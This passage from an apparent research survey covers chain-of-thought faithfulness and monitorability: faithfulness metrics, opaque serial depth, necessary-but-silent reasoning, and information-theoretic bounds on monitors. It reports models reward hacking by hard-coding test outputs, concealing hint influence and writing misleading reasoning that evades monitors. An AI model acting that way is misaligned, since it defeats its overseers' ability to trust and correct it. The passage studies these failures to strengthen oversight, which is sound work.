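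The experts saw only the text, so they looked for visible faults, such as skipped steps or an argument that covers only the chosen option. These judgements can be uncertain. In one example, a model had to say what "coma" originally stood for, and one of the options was "Cessation Of Motor Activity". The model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it didn't stand for anything, and chose the right answer. The experts labelled this unfaithful, saying that the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. But a word borrowed from Greek isn't an acronym, so the conclusion follows naturally from that reasoning.

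Shen and colleagues then tested 11 ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning automatically. These are the κ values for agreement with the experts on the logic questions, for four of the methods:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges the whole text | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Model judges each step | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
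| Inserted mistakes | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Early answering | −0.11 | −0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The early-answering test does no better than chance for most of these models. The inserted-mistakes test does better on some algebra problems, where each step depends on the one before. For Llama, its F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) was 66.7 on algebra, close to the whole-text judge's 67.8.

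The judge's lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge reads the same text as the experts and its prompt repeats the definitions they used. It should therefore agree with them more than a test that measures something else. If a model settles on an answer and then writes a flawless argument for it, the experts and the judge would probably both accept the argument. Early answering might detect that the answer came first, but it would score lower for disagreeing with the experts' label.

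The experts were also more likely to call a text unfaithful when its answer was wrong (52%) than when it was right (23%). A rule that ignores the reasoning and calls every wrong answer unfaithful would reach a κ of 0.29 across the whole collection, about as good as the best result for inserted mistakes in the table. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that metric-based detection fails where models are wrong.

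### Steps that look important and steps that move the answer

In September 2026, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether a reader can tell from the text which steps matter. The readers were language models, not people. Before and after each step of a solution, the researchers had the original model finish the problem 50 times, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. A step's importance is the change in that share:

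```
importance = share reaching the answer after the step − share reaching it before
```

On one geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look similar, but the first didn't change the share, while the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

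The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. In solutions by Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, about 2% of steps were consequential. The readers scored the steps, and the researchers checked whether the consequential ones ranked near the top. On their measure, a random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect reader would score only about 0.5 to 0.6, because 50 attempts give an imprecise estimate of importance.

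The best reader without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about one-ninth of that ceiling. Readers trained for the task reached 0.28–0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, but only 0.065–0.10 on solutions with right ones. This may be partly because wrong solutions often go wrong where the model states its final answer, which gives readers an easy clue. Untrained readers improved with size, so stronger judges might do better than those tested here. Size made little difference among the trained readers.

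Importance in this sense differs from necessity. Suppose a model always solves the triangle problem from earlier. The share of answers reaching 30 cm is 100% before and after every step, so no step has any importance, including the one where the model works out the third side. But if someone changes that side from 13 to 14, the model may well answer 31, and an editing test would then count the step as necessary.

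Importance can also disagree with the hint test. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking switched on, 100 personal stories and asked whether the author was in the wrong. The share of responses with at least one consequential step was 58% without a hint and 15% with a hint that the author was not in the wrong. The hint usually determined the answer before the model wrote anything. If the model then writes that it is following the hint, it passes the hint test with an accurate explanation, although none of its sentences changed the answer.

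### Training on one measure

Correlations across existing texts don't show whether improving one score would improve the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* tested this with a method called FaithMATE. The researchers sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one measure, and picked the best and the worst. They trained the model either to imitate the best or to prefer it to the worst, then scored the trained model on every measure.

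They did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on science and logic questions. The measures were Lanham and colleagues' four edits, the unlearning test, and CC-SHAP, which compares the words of the prompt that influence the reasoning with those that influence the answer. (CC-SHAP took too much computing to train on, so they used it only for scoring.)

Training on one of the four edits improved the score on another in 96 of 144 cases, or 67%. If the measures were unrelated, about half would improve by chance. Training on the unlearning test improved the other scores more often, in 47 of 55 cases. These counts include any increase, however small. The average gain was at most 0.02, on scales that run from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1.

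Some results for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions show what can happen:

| Training | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Filler | Paraphrasing (best at 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| On inserted mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| On early answering and on filler, then merged | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

Training on inserted mistakes nearly doubled that score, left the early answering score almost unchanged and lowered the paraphrasing score. Across all models and question sets, it lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. The measures disagree partly because a model scores well on paraphrasing if its answer stays the same after an edit, but scores well on the other three if its answer changes. A model that became more sensitive to every edit would therefore score better on those three and worse on paraphrasing.

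Some of the gains that transferred may not be gains in faithfulness. Accuracy on the science questions rose in every training run. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B selected a spa trip as the best option for health before training, even though its reasoning was that a spa trip might not improve health. After training, its reasoning supported that answer. This change should raise several scores, but the model could have selected the spa trip in the same way both times.

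A single faithfulness score hides these differences. The average of the four columns would be much higher for the merged model than for the untrained one, even though the merged model's answers are less robust to rewording of the reasoning. An improvement on one measure is some evidence of improvement on others, but no one measure can replace the rest.

### Building cases with a known answer

Researchers sometimes check a new measure against an older one. Jia and colleagues tested whether their measures ranked two models in the same order as how readily the models mention hints. Most did, but one measure of necessity reversed the order. With only two models, a meaningless measure would get the order right half the time.

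A stricter check needs cases where the true explanation is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates them by changing what a model treats as true. One version of the model treats Rihanna as a researcher, and another treats her as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation that she is a researcher is therefore faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. A good measure should score the faithful explanation higher, which guessing would do half the time.

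None of the seven measures was significantly better than guessing on every task with both models. On fact-checking questions, the measure that replaces the reasoning with filler identified the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B but only 28% for Gemma-2-9B. Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure, scoring above 50% in all eight comparisons, but it was significantly better than guessing in only five. No measure was significantly better than guessing on questions that required several facts.

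Some scores were close to zero, much lower than guessing would score, mostly because of ties. Several measures give only a yes or no, and they get no credit when they give both explanations the same verdict. The yes-or-no version of early answering scored 3% on Qwen's fact-checking questions, while a version that used the change in the answer's probability scored 75%.

These cases also depend on the edit working. Zaman and Srivastava mostly supplied the new fact in the prompt, so the old fact was still in the weights. They checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. The models nearly always did on the fact-checking questions, but less than half the time on analogies about capital cities, so the labels for those analogies may be wrong. Zaman and Srivastava also constructed most of the explanations to mention the new fact,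 because the models' own explanations often left it out. A measure that does well here can identify which of two stated facts a model was given, but it might still fail on a long chain of thought when nobody knows what caused the answer.

Training a model from scratch gives more control. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic problems with a single reasoning step, and added errors to the training data. It measured whether the written steps were consistent with each other and whether changing the reasoning changed the answer. The two measures agreed, indicating faithful reasoning until the errors in the training reasoning passed a threshold, and then getting sharply worse. But with one kind of problem and one step, the measures have few ways to disagree.

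Young's *Lie to Me* describes another approach, in which the model translates the question into a program and the program computes the answer. This guarantees that the program produced the answer, but the program doesn't show why the model translated the question as it did. The approach also only works for questions that can be written as code.

### Reading a published percentage

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
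|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | An influence that changed the answer but that the text leaves out | Influences nobody planted, and false statements elsewhere in the text |
| Reversed question | Arguments for contradictory answers | Biases that don't lead to a contradiction |
| Edited reasoning | Whether the answer depends on the text | Steps the model can repair or work out again, and whether the text describes the computation |
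| Unlearning a sentence | Whether the model relies on a stated fact when it answers directly | Unstated influences, and whether the model uses the sentence once it is written |
| Repeated completion from each step | Where in the text the answer becomes more or less likely | Necessary steps that the model always gets right |
| Probes and steering | Whether the answer is predictable early, and whether an internal state affects it | Most of how the model reached the answer |
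| Expert or model judge | Visible gaps and contradictions | A convincing text that leaves out the real cause |

Anthropic's figure of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 covers only answers that changed to match a particular set of hints, as scored by one judge, so it isn't the share of R1's explanations that are true. With differently worded hints, Young obtained 74.8% for R1 from Sonnet and 94.8% from the search and vote.

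Comparisons within one study are safer, especially if they hold up when the classifier changes. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate of acknowledging hints was 60 points higher than Seed-1.6-Flash's with the search and vote and 50 points higher with Sonnet, so a reader can be fairly confident that DeepSeek discloses these hints more often. But Qwen3.5-27B led OLMo-3.1-32B by 27 points with the search and vote and trailed it by 13 with Sonnet, a reversal that a reader who saw only one of the results could not detect.

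## How much a model can work out without writing it down

None of Xin's models could track four swaps without written steps. A limit of this kind follows from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. To produce each token, a transformer passes activations through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use what lower layers have computed for this token or earlier ones, but results from higher layers can return to lower ones only through the token the model writes, which becomes input for the next pass. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any long enough chain of serial steps must pass through the written text at some point.

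Only steps that depend on one another count towards this limit. A model can do many separate sums in parallel in one pass, but if each sum needs the result of the one before, it eventually runs out of layers, and the text must then contain information that the model uses. People may not be able to understand that information, since a model could in principle give its tokens meanings that nobody else can decode. However, Korbak and colleagues point out that pretraining on human writing gives models a strong tendency towards ordinary language.

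### Counting the longest hidden path

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through something readable. They measure length in elementary operations rather than layers, because layers can contain very different amounts of computation. Each operation either combines two numbers, such as by addition or multiplication, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path, so operations that run in parallel don't add to the depth.

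Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function. That makes 2 operations in a row.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1), adds the four products (2, because it can add them in pairs and then add the two sums), and applies the activation function (1). That makes 4.
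- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The longest path has 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 operations. With eight units in each hidden layer, each of the two additions would take three rounds instead of two, and the depth would rise only to 11, because width adds a lot of computation but very little depth.

In a language model, the count restarts at every readable token. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. (Without the size limit, a giant table listing the output for every possible input would qualify.) Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the longest path in a circuit they can construct, which gives an upper bound. These are their bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at the maximum text length:

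| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The last figure, 11,662, counts single arithmetic operations, not steps of reasoning that the model can take without writing them down. The 27B model has about 27 times as many parameters as the 1B model but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 operations to the longest path in the 27B model, because only the sums over earlier tokens get longer.

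Other designs lack this property. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from each token to the next, so its longest path grows in proportion to the length of the text. Some experimental models feed their final internal state back in as the next input instead of writing a word, which also makes the path much longer if nobody can read those states. If a model has a persistent memory that nobody can read, the path has no bound, because any amount of computation could have gone into the memory's contents.

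### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which states count as readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the depth of DiffusionGemma, a model that doesn't write from left to right. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the internal representations of the likely tokens. People can read the tokens, but they need to do further work to interpret the vectors.

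| Model | Upper bound | Relative to Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the corresponding ordinary model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between revisions are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they aren't | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The highest figure applies only if DiffusionGemma makes all 48 revisions. It usually stops after 12 to 16, so its depth in practice would be about a third of that figure.

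To find out which figure applies, Engels and colleagues restricted each vector to a few candidate tokens. The model matched its normal performance on coding, maths and science benchmarks when they kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%. They then examined the candidates in responses to 800 user prompts. The more likely candidates were mostly the token that ended up in that position, a similar one, or one from a nearby position. Many of the eight-token sets also contained arbitrary words, because the model's first choice often had a very high probability.

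This supports the lower figure, with some reservations. Equal benchmark scores show that the model doesn't need the discarded information for those tasks, but the unrestricted model may still use it. Readable snapshots also don't show how one led to the next, since every token in the block can change at each revision and later words can influence earlier ones. Engels and colleagues found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as Gemma 4, but they warn that this may not hold for later models. DiffusionGemma's design pushes its vectors towards the representations of real tokens, and another model's design might not.

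The bounds can be hard to compare even between ordinary models. The bound for Gemma 4 31B is 13,750, well below the 21,235 for the smaller 26B A4B. The smaller model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that such models probably have less depth than models that use all their parameters. The ranking may therefore reflect how loose each bound is.

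In September 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter way to decide what is readable, and they followed it with a paper in November. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, restart the count only at outputs that meet three conditions:

- The model learned to produce these outputs in pretraining, by imitating text or other media that people understand, such as code.
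- Virtually every token it can output there has a meaning that comes from pretraining. This excludes continuous vectors and newly invented symbols.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, for instance by training it to encode its activations as words.

They call the result NLS depth. A model fails this test if it adds the representations of several words and feeds the sum back in. DiffusionGemma's blended vectors would seem to fail for the same reason, even though Engels and colleagues could mostly translate them into words.

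However, the standard never disqualifies a token because of ordinary reinforcement learning, even if that training makes the reasoning illegible. Sheffield and colleagues chose this rule so that a developer can work out the depth before training, and because it would be hard to say how much reinforcement learning is too much. But it lets a model that writes gibberish have the same NLS depth as one that writes clearly. Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting NLS depth alongside direct tests of monitorability. In open-weight models, NLS depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly.

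### More ability at a similar depth

Opaque depth became a public issue in September 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in part of GPT-6 Astra. A model built this way runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. If it runs ten layers three times, the longest path is as long as in a model with 30 layers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*

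Astra's reasoning is nevertheless harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The Stack reports that OpenAI was confident the architecture hadn't caused the decline, and that the decline came with a greater ability to do tasks without first writing out the reasoning. These statements are compatible because a depth bound sets only an upper limit, and a better-trained model can do more within the same limit.

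In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied where this ability comes from. They measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model performs without a chain of thought and by its controllability, meaning how well it can alter its reasoning text on request. Controllability matters because a model that has it might also be able to leave out evidence of misbehaviour.

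Performance without written reasoning improved as the base model's perplexity fell, meaning that it predicted text better. Some changes to the architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

Developers would find it difficult to avoid the first of these effects, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds a strong correlation between base models' perplexity and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought, and asks the other leading laboratories to publish their figures. Models with lower perplexity usually differ in other ways too, such as size, so a correlation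 can't isolate the cause. But if perplexity and the ability to work without a chain of thought keep improving together, an overseer has the same problem whatever the cause.

Controllability, or how often a model changes the way it writes its reasoning when told to, has risen quickly. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in OpenAI's tests, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. This is only weak evidence about whether models can evade monitoring, because according to Inc. Russia, some of OpenAI's tests found that models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor.

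Developers can offset some of the loss by using more computation. Inc. Russia also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation.

OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That limit is reassuring only if harder tasks make a model write down what an overseer wants to know. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitors in some tests.

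### Reasoning that is necessary but silent

Some evidence suggests that models write out their reasoning when a task requires it. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier monitoring failures came from tasks the model could do without its chain of thought, and that reasoning can be monitored when the model needs it to complete the task. Dhoot, in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, reports replicating the effect in eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, but when a hint required real computation, they wrote the computation out.

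In October 2026, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found cases where this breaks down. They used three tasks that are hard to do without written reasoning:

- diagnosing one of 10 thyroid conditions from 22 attributes, such as sex, medication and laboratory values
- choosing among 48 diagnoses from a patient's age, sex and answers in an interview
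- working out which of 14 sports an Olympic athlete competes in from eight attributes, such as height and host city.

They tested four Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models with up to 31 billion parameters. For each attribute, they deleted the sentence that stated it and compared how often the model still gave the right answer. Suppose Qwen3-8B is right in 50% of attempts when the prompt gives the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. Then at least 10 of every 50 right answers, or 20%, depended on the patient's sex:

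```
minimum share influenced = (rate with attribute − rate without) ÷ rate with attribute
monitorability score = share of right answers whose reasoning uses the attribute
                       ÷ minimum share influenced      (capped at 1)
```

If the reasoning treats sex as a factor in only 2% of the right answers, the score is 0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 0.1. Another language model judged whether the reasoning used the attribute or merely repeated it. Its judgments agreed with human labels about 93–95% of the time.

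To make sure the reasoning was necessary, Bürger and colleagues kept only cases where the model gave the right answer less than 1% of the time when forced to answer immediately. In the thyroid cases that qualified, sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's right answers, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor. Scores were also low for age and sex in the interview task. The researchers counted only cases in which removing the attribute lowered the success rate by more than 8 percentage points, so the percentages don't apply to all patients.

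The researchers tested whether the model does the difficult work in writing and then takes an attribute such as the patient's sex into account in a single step at the end. They took reasoning that the model had written without the attribute and found the point after which its preferred answer no longer changed. At that point they added the attribute to the prompt, but left the text and the model's stored activations for it unchanged. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence must enter while the model is producing its reasoning. Because the experiment froze the activations along with the words, it can't show how much of the influence travels through the words themselves.

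Bürger and colleagues offer three explanations, and the evidence doesn't settle which is right. First, the attribute may slightly bias many steps. Second, the model may use it implicitly, for instance by comparing a hormone level with the normal range for women without mentioning that the range depends on sex. A reader who sees "this value is high" then learns a real step in the diagnosis but not that the patient's sex affected it. Third, the model may reason about the attribute internally without writing that reasoning down.

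These results are compatible with those of Emmons and colleagues because the tasks differ in what the steps must be about. A model needs many steps to decode a complicated hint. A thyroid diagnosis also takes many steps, but few or none of them need to be about the patient's sex. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the property of interest itself requires a long enough run of steps, but they haven't tested this, and their tasks involve no misbehaviour.

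A low opaque serial depth wouldn't prevent such omissions. The bound limits the computation between one readable token and the next, but a model that writes 1,000 tokens makes about 1,000 passes, and an attribute could slightly influence each one without requiring a deep computation in any of them. The bound also doesn't show whether a model relied on its written reasoning for a task it could do in one pass. If a model can add 5, 12 and 13 in one pass, for example, its answer of 30 may not have come from the sum it wrote out. Even when a computation has to go through the text, the text may not be monitorable, just as text can contain information about an answer that a monitor can't use.

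A depth bound limits how many dependent operations a model can perform between two readable tokens. If a plan needs more than that, some part of it has to pass through the text. But nobody knows how many arithmetic operations a given act of deception would take, so for now the bounds are more useful for comparing architectures than for deciding which tasks are safe to monitor.

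## Information-theoretic bounds for a single model

A depth bound limits how much a model can compute without writing anything down. Information theory can bound how much a reader can learn from what the model did write.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If its possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is:

```
H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)
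```

Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

```
I(U;V) = H(U) − H(U|V)
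```

Here H(U|V) is the average uncertainty about U that remains for someone who knows V. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The report reduces uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so it carries 0.531 bits of information.

Conditional mutual information, I(U;V|W), is the same quantity for someone who already knows W. If that person has already seen the coin, the report adds nothing. But prior knowledge can also make a message more informative. Suppose the friend tosses two fair coins and says only that they match. Someone who has seen the second coin can then work out the first, while someone who has seen neither learns nothing about the first. Similarly, a chain of thought that ends "so the third option is right" helps only a reader who has the list of options.

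### Formulas for sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues use these quantities to define two of their three properties. With P for the prompt, C for the reasoning and A for the answer, as before:

```
sufficiency:    H(A|C) is low
completeness:   I(P;A|C) is close to zero
```

Necessity has no formula of this kind, because testing it takes an experiment. The other two are linked:

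```
I(P;A|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|P,C)
```

The last term can't be negative, so the prompt can never add more information than the reasoning leaves out. This is why perfect sufficiency implies completeness. In the earlier example, a hint overrides the reasoning in five cases out of 100. If there are two possible answers, the reasoning leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty, so the prompt can add at most that much on average. This seems little for a hint that decides all five of those cases.

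Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because that would require the probability of every text a model might write. Jia and colleagues estimate them in three ways:

- **Entropy.** They give the reasoning alone to a second model and measure how uncertain that model is about the answer. This estimates sufficiency.
- **Masking.** They stop the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt, or to the reasoning, and measure how far the answer's probabilities move. A small shift without the prompt indicates completeness, and a large shift without the reasoning indicates necessity.
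- **Gradients.** They calculate how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token's representation. If the sensitivities add up to 20 for the prompt, 70 for the reasoning and 10 for the answer itself, the prompt's share is 20% and the reasoning's is 70%. A low share for the prompt indicates completeness, and a high share for the reasoning indicates necessity.

The masking estimates use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a model answers yes with probability 0.9 normally but 0.5 when it can't use its reasoning, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats.

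The mask blocks only the answer's direct access to the prompt. The model computed its activations for the reasoning while attending to the prompt, so a hint could still reach the answer through those activations without appearing in the words. Jia and colleagues also found that the masking estimate of completeness becomes unreliable when a model gives its answer a probability close to 1, and they use the gradients as their main measures. The gradient shares add up sensitivities over tokens, so longer reasoning can get a larger share even if no single token matters more.

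The two-model check mentioned earlier compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four frontier models acting as judges, Qwen acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and the DeepSeek model 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the masking measure of necessity reversed the order. All these differences were statistically significant, which shows that the two models differ on each measure but not that they differ in faithfulness.

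The check treats the hint test as the standard, so the hint test's problems carry over to the new measures. The measure that disagreed with the hint test may be right about whether the reasoning was necessary. The hint may have settled Qwen's answer before Qwen wrote anything, as in Du and colleagues' experiment with personal stories. In that case, removing the reasoning would change little.

Jia and colleagues also changed how models learn, to favour the path through the reasoning. In the version that worked best overall, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to weight updates. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to repair faulty code and rewarded it for passing tests it could see. It learned to pass nearly all of them, often by hard-coding the expected outputs, but passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. After ordinary training, its reasoning almost never revealed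 the hard-coding. The model still cheated after the modified training, but its reasoning revealed this much more often.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths without any hints and tested it with wrong hints. The models from ordinary and modified training followed the hints about equally often. Disclosure of this in the reasoning declined steadily during ordinary training, but held steady or rose during modified training. This is better evidence than the code result because the training included no such hints.

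### A ceiling on what a reader can gain

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive a bound on how much reading a chain of thought can help a monitor. They use different letters:

- X is the prompt.
- Z is the reasoning.
- O is the output, such as an answer or a program.
- Y is a property of the output that the monitor wants to predict, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

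The bound compares two ideal readers, one who sees only the prompt and one who also sees the reasoning. Both know exactly how the model behaves and have unlimited computing power. If δ is the second reader's advantage in accuracy, then:

```
δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y;Z|X)), with the information in nats
```

The proof has four steps:

1. An ideal reader picks the most probable value of Y. For any given prompt and reasoning, the gain is therefore the highest probability of any value given both, minus the highest given the prompt alone.
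2. This gain can't exceed the total difference between the two sets of probabilities, which is the sum of the absolute differences for every value of Y.
3. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the total difference is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence between the two sets.
4. Averaging over prompts and reasoning gives δ on the left. On the right, the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, and the average divergence is I(Y;Z|X) by definition.

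Suppose that, given the prompt, a program is equally likely to cheat or not, and the reasoning lets a reader predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cheat. As with the report about the coin, the information is 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats. The ceiling on the gain in accuracy is √(2 × 0.368) = 0.86, while the actual gain is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The gain on a balanced yes/no question can never exceed 0.50, so a ceiling of 0.86 rules nothing out.

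Much of the slack comes from step 2. Probabilities add up to 1, so any increase in one value's probability is matched by an equal total decrease in the others. In the example, the right answer's probability rises by 0.4 and the wrong answer's falls by 0.4, so the total difference is 0.8, twice the gain. The gain is never more than half the total difference, which tightens the bound to √(I/2), or 0.43 in the example.

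Even the tighter bound allows a gain of 7 percentage points from only 0.01 nats of information. An estimate of the information therefore has to be extremely close to zero to rule out useful monitoring.

Anwar and colleagues also calculate the least information that a given accuracy requires. For a balanced yes/no property, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.119 bits, 90% requires 0.531 and 99% requires 0.919. Going from 90% to 99% takes almost as much extra information as going from 70% to 90%.

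### Why information about the output is not enough

Developers often don't know in advance which properties will matter, so they may prefer to measure what the reasoning reveals about the whole output. This quantity has two parts:

```
I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y)
```

The first part is information about the property, and the second is information about everything else in the output. Neither part can be negative, so reasoning that reveals nothing about the output reveals nothing about the property (an instance of the data processing inequality). But reasoning can reveal a lot about the output and still reveal nothing about the property.

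Suppose a model writes a program in Python or JavaScript with equal probability and, independently of the language, either solves the problem or hard-codes the expected outputs. Its reasoning reveals only the language. The reasoning then carries one bit of information about the program, but no information about whether the program cheats.

Low information about the output doesn't show that the reasoning is unused, either. Suppose a model can solve the triangle problem only by writing out the steps, and gets 30 cm every time. The output is certain given the prompt, so I(O;Z|X) is zero even though the model needs the written steps. I(O;Z|X) is therefore not always positive when a model needs its reasoning to do a task, as Anwar and colleagues state it must be.

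An ideal reader would gain nothing from that text because it already knows that the model will answer 30, but a real monitor that can't do the geometry might gain a great deal. The bound therefore limits how far any monitor can outperform the ideal reader of the prompt, but not how much a real monitor can improve on its own guess. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can make information easier to extract and that their bound doesn't account for this.

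### Two sources of monitor error

Real monitors do worse than ideal ones, and Anwar and colleagues separate two reasons. The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning. The earlier monitor that couldn't read French has a large information gap. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor judges the property once it knows the output. For example, it might foresee exactly which program the model will write but fail to recognise that the program cheats. Both are average KL divergences, and together they limit the loss of accuracy:

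```
loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))
```

The two errors have different remedies. A monitor that predicts the model better reduces the information gap, and a copy of the model reduces it to zero. This fits an experiment by Stickland and Korbak, which Anwar and colleagues cite, where a model trained to disguise its reasoning was its own best monitor. A more capable monitor, more computation or better instructions can reduce elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, because these models aren't good at encoding their reasoning, while a misleading rationalisation can easily distract a monitor.

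### Rewarding informative reasoning

The amount of information depends on how the model writes, so developers can train for it. Anwar and colleagues add a reward based on I(O;Z|X), which needs no labels. For each prompt, the model produces 16 chains of thought with their outputs, and each output gets a score:

```
score = log(probability of the output after its own reasoning)
        − log(average probability of that output over all 16 chains)
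```

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.05 after each of the other 15, its average probability is 1.55 ÷ 16 = 0.097, and the score is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.097) = 2.1 nats. If the output is equally likely after every chain, the score is zero. The score is then divided by the length of the output, so that longer outputs don't score higher just because of their length.

They tried this on three tasks with loopholes. In the coding task, a program only had to pass two tests that the model could see. In the maths task, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and earned the reward for anything that compiled, even a trivial statement. In some runs, the model also earned a reward when a monitor that read its reasoning judged that it wasn't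 cheating. The results at the end of training with 7-billion-parameter Qwen models were:

| Reward | Code: cheating / monitor accuracy | Maths: cheating / monitor accuracy | Lean: cheating / monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 95.7% / 92.5% | 99.1% / 31.9% | 85.1% / 16.0% |
| Task and monitor | 72.0% / 28.5% | 96.9% / 6.4% | 98.4% / 0.8% |
| Task, monitor and information | 11.9% / 88.9% | 1.3% / 94.3% | 25.8% / 51.2% |

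On maths and Lean, the reasoning became misleading even without a reward for fooling the monitor. The information reward greatly reduced cheating on all three tasks. A likely reason is that a genuine-looking derivation followed by an arbitrary negative number scores badly, since the number would be about as likely after any other derivation.

The monitor's accuracy is harder to interpret. If only 11.9% of programs cheat, a monitor that always answers "not cheating" is right about 88% of the time. On Lean, the same monitor would be right about 74% of the time, well above the real monitor's 51.2%. The higher accuracy may therefore mostly reflect less cheating, rather than reasoning that revealed it better.

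### Problems with the estimate

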